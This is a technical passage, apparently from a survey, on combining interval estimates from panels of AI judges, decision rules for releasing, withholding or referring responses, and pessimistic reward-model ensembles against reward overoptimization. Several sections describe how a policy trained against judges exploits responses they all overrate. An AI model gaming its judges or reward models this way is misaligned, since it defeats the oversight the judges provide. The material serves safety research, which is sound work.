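| Stakes, at the peak (Nau) | 0.30 | −0.50 |
| Trading, equal risk tolerance (Nau) | 0.179 | +0.10 |
| Multiplication, prior of 0.10 | 0.036 to 0.69 | −2.46 to +0.82 |

Two of these methods clearly favor release, though trading does so only by a small margin. Two clearly oppose it, and the other five are inconclusive. None of the papers on these methods tested them on AI judges, so there is no direct evidence about which would be most accurate.

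The pooling methods differ most in how they handle one bad judge. Suppose nineteen judges report 0.04 to 0.06 and a broken one reports 0.98 to 1. The hull is then 0.04 to 1. The smallest discount that makes the intervals meet is 48%, which gives a pool of 0.51. The result would be the same with only one judge on each side. Equal trust also gives a pool near the middle, 0.51 to 0.53, because it counts the nineteen judges as one group. Averaging the groups by size gives 0.09 to 0.11, and Nau's curve peaks at 0.06 with an incoherence of 4.7%. Using only the largest group excludes the broken judge.

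But the same methods would suppress a lone judge that was right. If the third judge in the original example was the only one that could search the web, discarding its interval would be a serious mistake. Nau's stakes aren't always robust to a bad judge either. When nineteen judges assign harm a probability near zero, a twentieth with an equal stake and a lower probability of, say, 0.03 moves the peak to 0.03.

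Trust, stakes and reliability all give the developer a way to weight the judges, but the intersection and the smallest discount don't. Gasparin and Ramdas also prove a guarantee for weighted voting, but it holds only if the weights are fixed before anyone sees the intervals, so a developer can't give a judge more weight for reporting a narrow interval.

Adding judges makes an empty intersection more likely, even if the new judges are no worse than the existing ones. Suppose the judges' best estimates are drawn independently and uniformly from some range, and each judge reports an interval 80% as wide as that range, centered on its estimate. The intersection will be empty 10% of the time with three judges, 56% with nine and 92% with nineteen. The smallest discount never shrinks as judges join, because the gap between the extreme estimates never narrows, but averaged groups and Nau's averaged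 curve can stabilize. Majority voting improves with more judges if their errors are independent, but AI judges often share training data or a base model, which can correlate their errors.

The amount of computation matters less than these differences when a panel has only a few judges and asks a yes-or-no question, but it becomes a problem with large panels and many outcomes. Troffaes's method requires solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem, with one variable for every coherent group, and the number of groups can grow exponentially. Nau's first method also uses linear programs, but for a single event their size depends only on how many intervals the judges give. In Destercke and Antoine's tests, computation took three to eight times as long with 50 trees as with 10.

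### Emptiness as an alarm

Since the repairs give such different results, a developer might prefer to send any response with an empty intersection to a person instead of repairing the pool. A person can read the judges' reasons and notice that the third judge found something the others missed, which no formula applied to the three intervals can do.

But the alarm is only as reliable as the judges' intervals. Judges that report single numbers would almost always set it off, and a judge that always reports 0 to 1 would never contribute to it. Even with three judges that each have 95% coverage, up to 15% of responses could go to a reviewer, or 150,000 a day on a service that checks a million.

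Many of those reviews would be pointless. If two judges report 0.01 to 0.02 and 0.03 to 0.04, their intersection is empty, but both support release. It makes more sense to call a person only when the conflict could change the decision. It could in the example, because the first judge's whole interval is below the limit of 0.2 and the third judge's is above it. Checking for an empty intersection can also miss conflicts that need review. Intervals of 0.02 to 0.25 and 0.25 to 0.50 share a single point, so their intersection isn't empty, although the judges hardly agree.

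Measuring the degree of conflict avoids a sharp boundary between empty and non-empty intersections. The smallest discount and Nau's incoherence would both work as measures. Bronevich uses a third, the amount of contradiction, which for two distributions is one minus the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The closest probabilities of harm in the first and third judges' intervals are 0.10 and 0.30. The smaller probabilities are then 0.10 for harm and 0.70 for no harm, so the contradiction is 0.20. Bronevich keeps this amount as a separate quantity in the pooled result, so the pool remains defined when the intersection is empty.

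*EvidentialRAG* (2026) applies a related idea to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. When documents conflict, the system can count the conflict as ignorance instead of rescaling the remaining evidence, which would make it look more certain. It also records the average conflict as a separate diagnostic. Treating the judges' contradiction of 0.20 as ignorance would give a range for harm of 0.10 to 0.30. The pipeline would pass on both the range and the 0.20, so later stages would still have a record of the disagreement.

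Counting conflicts over many responses can also reveal problems with the panel. If one judge is regularly outside the largest coherent group, a developer should check it against cases with known answers before removing it, because it may be the only judge that detects a certain kind of harm.

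## Deciding from a set: accept, reject or refer

A release check that keeps the judges' disagreement must still produce a decision about the response. In the running example, the hull of the three judges' estimates of the probability of harm runs from 0.05 to 0.40. The expected value of releasing the response is therefore between −1 and +0.75, while withholding it is worth 0. Some decision rules always select one action, but others can permit both, and the system can then refer the response to a person.

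### Rules that always give an answer

Under maximin expected utility, the system takes the action with the highest lower expectation. The lower expectation is −1 for release and 0 for withholding, so the system withholds. Elkin credits the axioms behind this rule to the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. In infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning agents that grew out of AI alignment research, the agent also chooses the plan with the best worst-case expected result over a credal set. Worst-case optimization applies a similar idea to reward-model scores.

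Minimax regret compares each action with the best one available. If the probability of harm is 0.40, releasing the response is worse than withholding it by 1. If the probability is 0.05, withholding is worse than releasing by 0.75. The system picks the action with the smallest worst-case shortfall, so it narrowly favors withholding.

A developer can reduce the largest shortfall further by randomizing. If it releases with probability q, the expected shortfall is q × 1 when the probability of harm is 0.40 and (1 − q) × 0.75 when it is 0.05. These are equal when q is about 0.43, which reduces the largest shortfall from 0.75 to about 0.43. However, few developers would want to explain that they had made a harmful release at random.

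A third rule, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, mixes the worst and best cases. With a weight of a on the worst case, release is worth

−a + 0.75(1 − a) = 0.75 − 1.75a,

which is positive only if a is below about 0.43. In this example the rule is just a linear pool of the first and third judges, because giving the third judge 43% of the weight and the first judge the rest produces an average of 0.2, the limit for release.

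### Rules that can leave the choice open

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares maximin with three rules that remove actions from a list and may leave several.

- **Interval dominance** removes an action if its highest expected value is below another action's lowest.
- **Maximality** removes an action if some other action has a higher expected value under every distribution in the set.
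- **E-admissibility**, the core of Levi's decision rule, removes an action unless it is best under at least one distribution in the set.

None of the three rules removes either action in the example, because the set contains probabilities of harm on both sides of the 0.2 limit. So the system refers the response. If the interval were 0.05 to 0.15, all three rules would leave release as the only option.

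The rules can give different results when there are more options. Suppose the system could also release a shortened version or add a standard warning, with these invented payoffs.

| Action | If harmless | If harmful | Expected value | Which rules keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | +1 | −4 | −1.00 to +0.75 | all three |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | all three |
| Shorten | +0.3 | −1.7 | −0.50 to +0.20 | interval dominance, maximality |
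| Add a warning | +0.8 | −3.8 | −1.04 to +0.57 | interval dominance |

Adding a warning is worse than plain release at every probability from 0.05 to 0.40. Interval dominance misses this because it compares the warning's best case with release's worst case, even though the two can't hold at once. Maximality compares the two actions under each distribution, so it rules out adding a warning.

Shortening survives maximality because no single action always beats it. It is better than withholding when the probability of harm is below 0.15, and better than release when that probability is above 0.23. But it is never the best of the four actions, so E-admissibility removes it. A system that randomly released the full response 40% of the time and withheld it otherwise would do better than shortening by 0.1 at every probability.

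Maximin can select an action of this kind. In Troffaes's example, a coin has a probability of heads between 28% and 70%, and a person must choose one of six bets. Maximin selects a bet that pays 2.35 for certain, but choosing at random between two of the other bets, with probabilities of 20% and 80%, has an expected value of 2.40 whatever the coin's bias. If such random choices count as options, maximality and E-admissibility permit the same options. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show that the two criteria can still differ if the credal set lacks part of its boundary, but the hull of a finite panel always includes its boundary.

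E-admissibility is also the only one of the three rules whose result can depend on whether the set includes averages of the judges' estimates. Suppose the shortened version were better, worth +0.6 if harmless and −1.4 if harmful. It would be the best action when the probability of harm is between 0.13 and 0.30. No judge's estimate is in that range, so E-admissibility keeps the shortened version if the set is the hull but removes it if the set contains only the three estimates. Removing it seems a mistake, since by every judge's estimate it is at most 0.25 worse than the best action. By contrast, release is worse than withholding by 1 on the third judge's estimate, and withholding is worse than release by 0.75 on the first's.

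### Could a well-chosen average do the same?

Maximin withholds the response in the example, but so does any average that gives the third judge enough weight. For any single choice between releasing and withholding, a developer can find weights that lead to the same result. Keeping the set may therefore seem pointless if the pipeline ends in one act.

This objection is correct for a single decision, but no fixed set of weights can match maximin over many decisions. In this example, maximin releases a response only if every judge puts the probability of harm below 0.2. A weighted average that matched it would have to release a response when all three judges give 0.19, and withhold it when any one judge gives 0.40 and the others give 0. But at least one judge must have a third of the weight or less. When that judge gives 0.40 and the others give 0, the average is at most 0.133, so a rule that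 releases responses at 0.19 would release this one too.

Even with a single credal set, maximin can lead to choices that fit no single distribution. In the earlier example, a bag holds 100 marbles, 30 of them red and the rest blue or yellow. Maximin favors a $1 ticket on red over one on blue, because their lower expectations are 30 cents and zero. It also favors a ticket on "blue or yellow" over one on "red or yellow", by 70 cents to 30. The first choice fits only distributions where red is more likely than blue, and the second fits only those where blue is more likely than red.

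The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that many experimental subjects choose this way in a similar problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg. People dispute whether this is sensible. One explanation is that people are used to bets in which the other side can manipulate the odds. Worrying about manipulation would be a mistake if nobody could tamper with the marbles, but it is reasonable with a policy rewarded during training for high scores from its judges.

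The best reply to the objection is that the set gives the system a reason to refer. If all three judges gave 0.183, they would all support release, with no disagreement to resolve. The average is the same in the actual example, but one judge's estimate counts strongly against release. The encyclopedia's test for telling such indecision from indifference is whether a small improvement to one option settles the choice. If all three judges gave 0.20, release and withholding would be equally good, and raising the value of a harmless release from 1 to 1.1 would make release better. In the example, the same change gives release expected values from −0.94 to +0.85, so the choice remains open.

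A developer could also average the estimates and refer any response on which they are far apart. This would often work, but the right threshold for "far apart" depends on the decision. Estimates of 0.50 and 0.90 both support withholding, even though they are further apart than 0.05 and 0.40. The three rules above account for the decision automatically.

With a set, the developer also doesn't have to defend a choice of weights. In the example, a modest change in the weights reverses the decision, and without track records there may be no good reason to prefer one weighting to another. But this advantage depends on the decision rule. Hurwicz's rule also requires a choice of weight, and maximin effectively gives all the weight to whichever judge is most pessimistic about the action.

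Deciding by the average can also lead to referral, once review is assigned a penalty. Suppose a reviewer always reaches the right decision and each review carries a penalty of 0.5. If the probability of harm is p, referral is worth (1 − p) − 0.5 = 0.5 − p. At the average of 0.183, that is +0.317, compared with +0.083 for release, so a system that had only the average would refer the response. It would do the same if every judge's estimate were 0.183. Maximin would also refer the response, because referral is worth at least +0.10 across the set. If the penalty were 0.7, referral could be worth as little as −0.10, and maximin would again withhold the response.

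Referring every case in which the set doesn't settle whether to accept or reject ignores the cost of review. This is convenient if the developer can't estimate that cost, but wasteful if reviewers are scarce.

### The costs of caution and indecision

A cautious rule accepts fewer responses as the panel grows. Suppose each judge wrongly puts the probability of harm above 0.2 for 5% of harmless responses, and the judges' errors are independent. Under maximin, the system withholds 14% of harmless responses with three judges, 37% with nine and 62% with nineteen. Rules that can leave the choice open refer nearly all of these responses instead, which gives reviewers more work.

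Sequences of decisions cause a different problem. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines someone who gives rain a probability of 10% to 80% and knows they will be offered two bets, one right after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But the expected value of bet A ranges from −$5 to +$12.50, and that of bet B from −$7.50 to +$10. Maximin leads the person to refuse each bet, and E-admissibility permits it. Elga considers it irrational to refuse both.

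The person could avoid this with a stricter rule, such as replacing the interval with its midpoint, 45%, and would then accept at least one of the bets. But they would also have to put a value of exactly $45 on a ticket that pays $100 if it rains. Elga argues that evidence too vague to support an exact probability can't support an exact price either, so a strict rule removes the reason for having a set.

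Elga also rejects three compromises. In the first, refusing bet A narrows the person's probability of rain to between 60% and 80%, which makes bet B attractive. Elga objects that refusing a bet is not evidence about the weather. In the second, a person who refuses bet A should plan to accept bet B. In the third, refusing both bets can be irrational as a sequence even if each refusal is acceptable. Elga replies to the second and third that bet B has the same payoffs whether or not the person has refused bet A, so someone who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

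Philosophers have challenged Elga's argument. Chandler shows that at least one decision rule for sets satisfies a slightly weaker version of Elga's requirement. According to the encyclopedia, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich also found a rule that forbids refusing both bets, and Elga has acknowledged this in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele reply that this rule has strange consequences elsewhere, and that a rule may reasonably permit refusing both bets. *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* offers another answer to Elga, but the encyclopedia cites an argument that the paper's theory has trouble with a version of Ellsberg's choices.

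An automated pipeline can avoid this problem more easily than a person can. If the developer has it evaluate both bets together, accepting both is worth $5 under every distribution, so every rule described here excludes refusing both. Elga's objection to plans is also weaker for software, because a developer can program a system to follow a plan even if it has no further reason to. Both approaches work only when the system has information about which decisions are coming. A release check that handles requests one at a time usually lacks that information, and it can still make a series of cautious choices that is worse than an available alternative. Dilation creates a similar need to plan ahead.

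### A test on language models

*Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* tests interval dominance on language models that answer questions. For each of three models (Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B), the credal set is the hull of the distributions from five adapters trained for that model. The system commits to an answer whose lower probability is higher than the upper probability of every alternative. If there is no such answer, it returns every answer that interval dominance has not ruled out.

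For multiple-choice questions, the system applies the rule to the first token (a word or part of a word) of the answer. Using the first token doesn't work well for open questions. In one case, a passage about Diwali mentioned special holiday meals, and the question was what families make for the event. The probability that the answer would start with "special" ranged from 0.03 to 0.94 across the adapters, largely because they differed in whether they capitalized it.

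For open questions, the system therefore generates whole answers, uses the adapters to group them by meaning, and adds up the probabilities for each meaning. All five answers to the Diwali question had the same meaning. That meaning had a lower probability of 0.78, and the system correctly committed to it. The search can't generate every possible answer, so the system adds the leftover probability to the upper probability of every meaning.

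The tests used 500 questions from each of two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge. They also used 250 questions from CoQA, where each question is about a passage, and 250 from each of two versions of TriviaQA, one with a passage and one without. The table shows the range across the three models.

| Test | Questions on which the system committed | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|
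| Multiple choice | 73–91% | about 90–98% |
| CoQA | 31–48% | 91–96% |
| TriviaQA, no passage | 24–46% | 95–96% |
| TriviaQA, with passage | 1–6% | 94–100% |
| CoQA, wrong passage | 4–8% | 22–33% |
| OpenBookQA, corrupted supporting fact | 65–71% | 89–96% |

The system was usually right when it committed to an answer, but on TriviaQA with the passage it committed on at most 6% of questions, even though its top answer was right 76% to 86% of the time. The adapters formatted their answers differently, so about 80% of the probability was on answers that the search had not written out.

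When the experimenters replaced the CoQA passage with a wrong one, the system committed to an answer far less often, even though no one had adjusted a threshold. It still committed to between 9 and 19 unsupported answers per model, and most of them were wrong.

The baselines included the original model's confidence, two methods that randomly vary one adapter's weights, and semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of repeated answers varies. The most useful comparison is with the average of the same five adapters. When each method skipped the 20% of questions with its highest uncertainty scores, the credal method was usually at least as accurate as the average. Its largest gains were about 8 percentage points, but under 4 when the average instead used an uncertainty score based on the adapters' disagreement. On TriviaQA with the passage, the average was more accurate for all three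 models.

The averaged adapters could also produce almost the same sets of answers if given the number of answers to include for each question. The credal rule's contribution was to choose that number. The average needs a threshold to decide when to answer. When the experimenters set the threshold so that both methods answered the same number of ordinary CoQA questions, the average answered more questions with wrong passages than the credal rule did for Llama and Gemma, but not for Qwen.

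The credal rule behaves as if it had a threshold, although it has no visible one. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one −κ, and not answering 0. Maximin then commits to an answer if the answer's lower probability is at least κ / (1 + κ). When κ is 1, this threshold is 0.5, and maximin and the credal rule agreed on at least 98.4% of questions in each of the paper's tests. The credal rule therefore weighs a wrong answer about as heavily as a right one. When κ is 4, as in the release example, the threshold is 0.8, and Llama answers 16% of the CoQA questions instead of 40%.

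A developer who applied the credal rule directly to the labels "harmful" and "harmless" would therefore get a dangerous result. In the example, the lower probability of "harmless" is 0.60 and the upper probability of "harmful" is 0.40, so the system would choose "harmless" and release the response. Interval dominance leads to referral only if the system compares the expected values of the actions, which account for the greater severity of harm.

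The experiment is only indirect evidence about panels of judges, because all five adapters for a model can inherit its errors. In the multiple-choice tests, the paper sorted questions into 30 groups by confidence and checked whether each group's accuracy fell inside the average interval. It did for 24 groups. For the other six, accuracy was below the lower bound, so the adapters had agreed too closely. A panel of separately trained judges might share fewer errors, but the paper didn't test one.

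The task also used questions with known answers, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether a response is harmful. When tested on harmful requests, the adapters committed to an answer on 33% to 97% of them, compared with 23% to 38% of harmless requests. The answers they committed to were refusals, which all the adapters had inherited from the model's safety training. Strong agreement therefore showed that the adapters would answer alike, but not whether the request was safe.

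Finally, nobody trained a policy against the adapters or used them to select the best of many responses. The wrong passages were simple substitutions that made the adapters disagree more. Optimization would favor responses that all five adapters overrate, and the system would decide confidently on those responses instead of referring them.

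## Reward-model ensembles read as sets

Most tests of pessimism on AI judges have used ensembles, groups of reward models that score the same responses. Reward models output scores, but a credal set contains probability distributions, so someone has to decide what the distributions are about before an ensemble can be treated as a credal set.

A reward-model ensemble can be read as a set of predictions about human choices. If one reward model scores A one point above B and another scores B one point above A, the Bradley-Terry formula turns those gaps into predictions that raters will choose A 73% and 27% of the time, respectively. The convex hull of those predictions is the interval from 0.27 to 0.73.

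Training a policy requires expected scores, and for that purpose the distributions can be about which reward model is right. Someone with no idea which one is right would keep every way of dividing the probability among them. If reward model i is right with probability wᵢ, the expected score of a policy π is

w₁E_π[r₁] + … + w_K E_π[r_K],

where E_π[rᵢ] is the average score that reward model i gives the policy's responses. The lower expectation is therefore the lowest of these K averages.

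Reading an ensemble as a set assumes that at least one reward model, or some average of them, is close to right. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting trade-off. A small set may contain no good approximation to human preferences, but a very large one keeps the policy almost where it started, because for any change, some reward model in the set will penalize it.

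### Three ways to combine the scores

Coste and colleagues define three rules for turning an ensemble's scores for a response into one reward.

- **Mean reward** is the average of the scores.
- **Worst-case reward** is the lowest score.
- **Variance-penalized reward** is the average minus λ times the variance of the scores, where the developer chooses λ.

Taking the mean offers little protection if one reward model greatly overrates a response. Taking the worst-case reward is safe as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response, and it has no parameters to tune.

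The variance penalty grows when a reward model disagrees with the others, whether its score is higher or lower. Suppose λ is 0.5 and five reward models all give a response a score of 1. If one of them raises its score to 6, the mean rises to 2 but the variance rises to 4, so the reward falls from 1 to 0. A developer may want that if the 6 is probably an error, but the reward also falls if the response is good and only one model has the knowledge to score it correctly. The penalty also depends on the units of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance. *Helping or Herding* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem with units by subtracting the standard deviation instead.

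### The worst case for a response and for a policy

Worst-case optimization resembles the lower expectation, but it is stricter. Suppose two reward models score three responses as follows.

| | A | B | C | Even mix of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Second reward model | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Lower of the two | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Worst-case optimization takes the minimum reward for each response before it averages over the policy. It gives A and B a reward of 0 and C a reward of 0.3, so training moves the policy toward C. The lower expectation averages over the policy first and then takes the minimum, so it favors a policy that gives A and B half the time each, which is worth 0.5 under both reward models.

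In general,

E_π[minᵢ rᵢ] ≤ minᵢ E_π[rᵢ].

The left side describes an adversary who can switch reward models after seeing each response, and the right side one who must pick a reward model and keep it. By switching, the adversary in the example creates a reward function that scores the responses at 0, 0 and 0.3. No weighted average of the two reward models gives those scores, because the scores for A and B add up to 1 in every weighted average.

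If a system must return one response to one prompt without randomizing, both methods choose C. The difference matters in training, where a policy produces varied responses to many prompts. The policy can hedge without randomizing by following the first reward model on some prompts and the second on others.

Whether to hedge depends on what a low score means. Whichever reward model is right, the even mix gives half the users a response that scores 0, whereas C gives every user one that scores 0.3. The mix's higher average probably justifies using it if a score of 0 means a dull answer, but if 0 means dangerous advice, good answers to other users don't make up for it, and the stricter rule is more appropriate.

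Theoretical work has mostly used the whole-policy version. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) considers reward models that are linear in known features of the response. Its method builds a confidence set around the best-fitting reward model and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over that set. In an example with four possible responses, a policy that maximizes the best-fitting model's reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1, however many comparisons are used to fit the model. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

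Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, apply this idea to language models without training an ensemble. They keep most of a single reward model fixed and consider every setting of its final layer within a region around the learned weights. They prove that taking the worst case for the whole policy is less conservative than penalizing each response for its own uncertainty. The penalty for one response depends on the length of the vector representing it, while the penalty for a policy depends on the length of the average of these vectors over the policy's responses. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel, so the length of their average is less than their average length.

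### A formula between the mean and the minimum

Hahami and colleagues derive a formula that includes all three of Coste and colleagues' rules as limits or approximations. It starts from a probability distribution p over the reward r of a response. For an ensemble, p can give each reward model's score the same probability. An imagined adversary may replace p with another distribution Q to lower the expected reward, but has to pay for the change. The price is β times the KL divergence of Q from p, a measure of how different the two distributions are. The effective reward is the least that the adversary can achieve:

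min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p) }.

To solve this, let Z = E_p[e^(−r/β)], and let Q* be the distribution p(r)e^(−r/β) / Z, which shifts probability toward low rewards. Substituting Q* into the definition of KL divergence shows that, for every Q,

E_Q[r] + β KL(Q‖p) = β KL(Q‖Q*) − β log Z.

The only term on the right that depends on Q is KL(Q‖Q*), which is zero when Q equals Q* and positive otherwise. The minimum is therefore

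effective reward = −β log E_p[e^(−r/β)].

Economists and statisticians call this the entropic risk measure. When β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing p, and the formula gives the mean. As β approaches zero, the penalty vanishes and the formula gives the lowest score. If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the result is exactly μ − σ²/(2β), which is the variance-penalized reward with λ = 1/(2β).

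The normal approximation can be very inaccurate. Suppose eight reward models score a response 1 and two score it −1. The mean is then 0.6 and the variance is 0.64.

| β | Exact formula | Variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

When β is 0.1, the variance penalty gives −2.6, but no reward model scored the response below −1, so no weighting of the models could justify that figure. (Hahami and colleagues divide by K − 1 when estimating the variance, which would give −2.96.) When β is 1, the penalty is slightly too lenient, because the variance doesn't show that the unusual scores are all low.

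Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance version as a default for small ensembles. The exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when β is small, and the shape of p is hard to estimate from a handful of scores. With five reward models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%. A developer could keep the variance penalty but prevent the result from falling below the lowest score.

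The mathematics alone doesn't determine whether to be cautious. The same paper treats policy training as a form of Bayesian inference and derives a mirror-image formula, β log E_p[e^(r/β)], under which uncertainty raises the reward. In the example with β at 0.1, this formula gives 0.98. The argument for the pessimistic version is that training pushes a policy toward overrated responses.

The method also needs the distribution p, which a credal set does not require. If the ensemble had one reward model at 1 and one at −1, instead of eight and two, the exact formula with β at 1 would give −0.43 instead of 0.18, although the lowest score would still be −1. Counting the eight separately is right if they are independent but misleading if they are near copies of one another. The formula also treats hedging as strictly as worst-case optimization does, because its adversary acts on each response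 separately. With β at 0.1, it gives A and B in the earlier example a reward of 0.07 each and still prefers C.

### Why the scores need a common zero

Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed zero, so Eisenstein and colleagues warn that the minimum and median of an ensemble's scores are meaningless unless its reward models share a zero point.

Suppose the second reward model's scores in the example were all 5 higher, at 5, 6 and 5.3. The mean would still rank the responses in the same order, but worst-case optimization and the variance penalty would not. The first reward model's scores would be the lowest for every response, so worst-case optimization would choose A, and the second model's scores would have no effect. With λ at 0.5, A and B had equal variance-penalized scores before the shift, but A would now score 1 and B −1.5.

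Eisenstein and colleagues fix this during training by adding a small penalty on the square of r(chosen) + r(rejected) for each pair. This pushes the two scores toward opposite sides of zero, so for every reward model, zero falls roughly halfway between the scores of the two responses in a typical pair. Reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as ratings of toxicity, don't need this correction.

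Another solution is to measure every score against a baseline. Fisch and colleagues subtract the average score that each reward model gives the starting policy, which cancels any constant offset. Zhang and colleagues subtract the scores of reference responses, such as good answers written by people. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* gives another reason to use a baseline. Comparing responses provides no information about the value of features that all the responses share, so uncertainty about an absolute score can be unlimited even when the data determine the differences between scores well.

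The choice of baseline can change the decision. If we measure each score in the example against C, the even mix of A and B is still the best policy, with a gain of 0.2 under both reward models. If we measure against A, the lowest scores for A, B and C are 0, −1 and −0.7, and the best policy is to give A every time, because any change lowers the score under the first reward model. Using A as the baseline makes sense if A is what the system already does and the developer wants only changes that raise the score under every reward model, but it makes much less sense if A is an arbitrary reference point.

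### Giving one reward model extra trust

A pure worst case can make a policy timid. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, therefore mix it with the verdict of a reward model they consider the best guess, which they call nominal:

objective = λ × (expected nominal reward) + (1 − λ) × (lowest expected reward in the set).

Both parts include the usual KL penalty. If λ is 0.6, a response with a nominal score of 1 and a lowest score of −1 gets 0.2. This score is also a lower expectation. Its credal set contains every distribution over the reward models that gives the nominal model a probability of at least λ. The operation is the same as discounting a judge by mixing its opinion with total ignorance.

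Yan and colleagues build the set from one network with five output heads, each of which produces a mean and a standard deviation for the reward. The nominal reward for a response comes from the head with the smallest standard deviation. Different heads can therefore be nominal for different responses, and a head with an inaccurate mean sets the nominal reward whenever its standard deviation is the smallest. The formula takes the worst case over the whole policy, but in the experiments, as described, the system uses the lowest score across the heads for each response, which is a stricter rule.

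They also argue that low scores do little harm when the reward models are unreliable. If every response gets the same reward, the rewards give no signal for changing the policy. Taking the minimum brings the rewards closer together. For example, if five heads produced independent random scores with a standard deviation of 1, the lowest of the five would have a standard deviation of about 0.67. A policy trained on the lowest score would still learn from noise, but the noise would be smaller.

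### Pessimism in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on human choices without a separate reward model. It treats β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) as the score of a response y, where π_ref is the starting policy. A response therefore scores well if training has made it more likely.

Fisch and colleagues bring an ensemble back into this method. They look for the policy with the best worst-case gain over the starting policy, minus a KL penalty, taking the worst case over the whole policy. To make the set cover a suspected bias, they train five reward models on data in which the longer response wins between 20% and 80% of the time.

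They state a theorem that simplifies the search by identifying the solution as whichever reward model's best policy is closest to the starting policy. This can't be right in general for a finite list of reward models. One counterexample uses the scores for A, B and C, a starting policy that gives each response a third of the time, and β = 0.1. The first reward model's best policy gives A 99.9% of the time, and the second's gives B just as often. Each of these policies is about 0.43 worse than the starting policy according to the other reward model. A policy that gives A and B 47% of the time each, and C the other 6%, is about 0.05 better than the starting policy according to both.

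That policy is the best for the average of the two reward models. The theorem therefore holds if the set is convex, so including the averages matters here. The practical training method has a similar gap, because it has no step that searches for the even mix. In each batch, it fits the policy to whichever single reward model the policy already matches most closely, and adds a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

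Fisch and colleagues also show that the added penalty creates an implicit set even without an ensemble. For ordinary DPO, this set contains every reward function that fits the human choices almost as well as the best one, much like the relative-likelihood sets of Löhr and colleagues.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) use the per-response minimum instead. They split the preference data into separate parts, train a policy on each, and combine the policies by taking the lowest probability that any policy assigns to each response. They adjust each policy's probabilities by an offset calculated from responses in the other parts of the data, so that the implied scores have the same zero point.

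Suppose the offsets are zero and there are two policies. The first gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and the second gives them 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The lowest probabilities for A, B and C are then 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which rescale to 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The combined policy therefore favors C, the response on which the two policies agree.

Calculating the rescaling is infeasible for real text because it requires a sum over every possible response. The system can instead draw a response from one policy and accept it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives that response, divided by the probability the drawing policy gives it. If the first policy draws A, the system accepts it one time in seven, and it always accepts B or C. It accepts 40% of draws, so it needs 2.5 draws on average to get a response. This average rises when the policies disagree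 more, so the method is slower on disputed prompts, but the developer can use the average to measure the disagreement.

Barla and colleagues prove a guarantee for their method in a simplified setting with finitely many prompts and responses. The amount of data the method needs depends on how well the data cover one good policy, whereas the corresponding guarantee for ordinary DPO requires the data to cover every policy.

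### Worst-case regret

In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue that training should minimize worst-case regret instead of maximizing worst-case value. Regret is how far a policy's value falls below that of the best policy under the same reward function.

Their set surrounds a single reward model. They define it with the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to become another, and prove that only the average rewards matter. In the version they use for training, the set contains every reward function whose scores for a prompt differ from the reward model's by at most δ in total. If response i has score rᵢ and the policy gives it probability πᵢ, then

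worst-case value = Σ πᵢrᵢ − δ × (largest πᵢ),

worst-case regret = δ + maxᵢ (rᵢ − δπᵢ) − Σ πᵢrᵢ.

An adversary trying to reduce the policy's value lowers the score of the policy's most common response, while one trying to increase the policy's regret raises the score of a promising response that the policy rarely gives.

Suppose the scores are 1, 0.8 and 0, and δ is 0.5. The policy with the best worst-case value gives the first two responses half the time each, even though the first has a higher score. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret gives the first response 70% of the time and the second 30%. Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks all the responses correctly, the regret policy's true expected reward is at least as high as the value policy's. This condition is strong because overoptimization happens when a reward model ranks bad responses too high.

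A language model has too many possible responses to list, so the training method estimates the worst case from a sampled group. It adds a bonus to each response's score, and the bonus is largest for responses with high scores and low probabilities. The method has no KL penalty, but it increases δ as the policy moves away from its starting point, on the assumption that the reward model becomes less reliable there.

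Another advantage of regret for ensembles is that it compares scores only within each reward model, so the models don't need a common zero. If we add 5 to all of the second reward model's scores in the example, the even mix of A and B still has a regret of 0.5 under both reward models, and C still has a regret of 0.7. But the scales have to match. If the second reward model's scores doubled, the best policy would give B two-thirds of the time.

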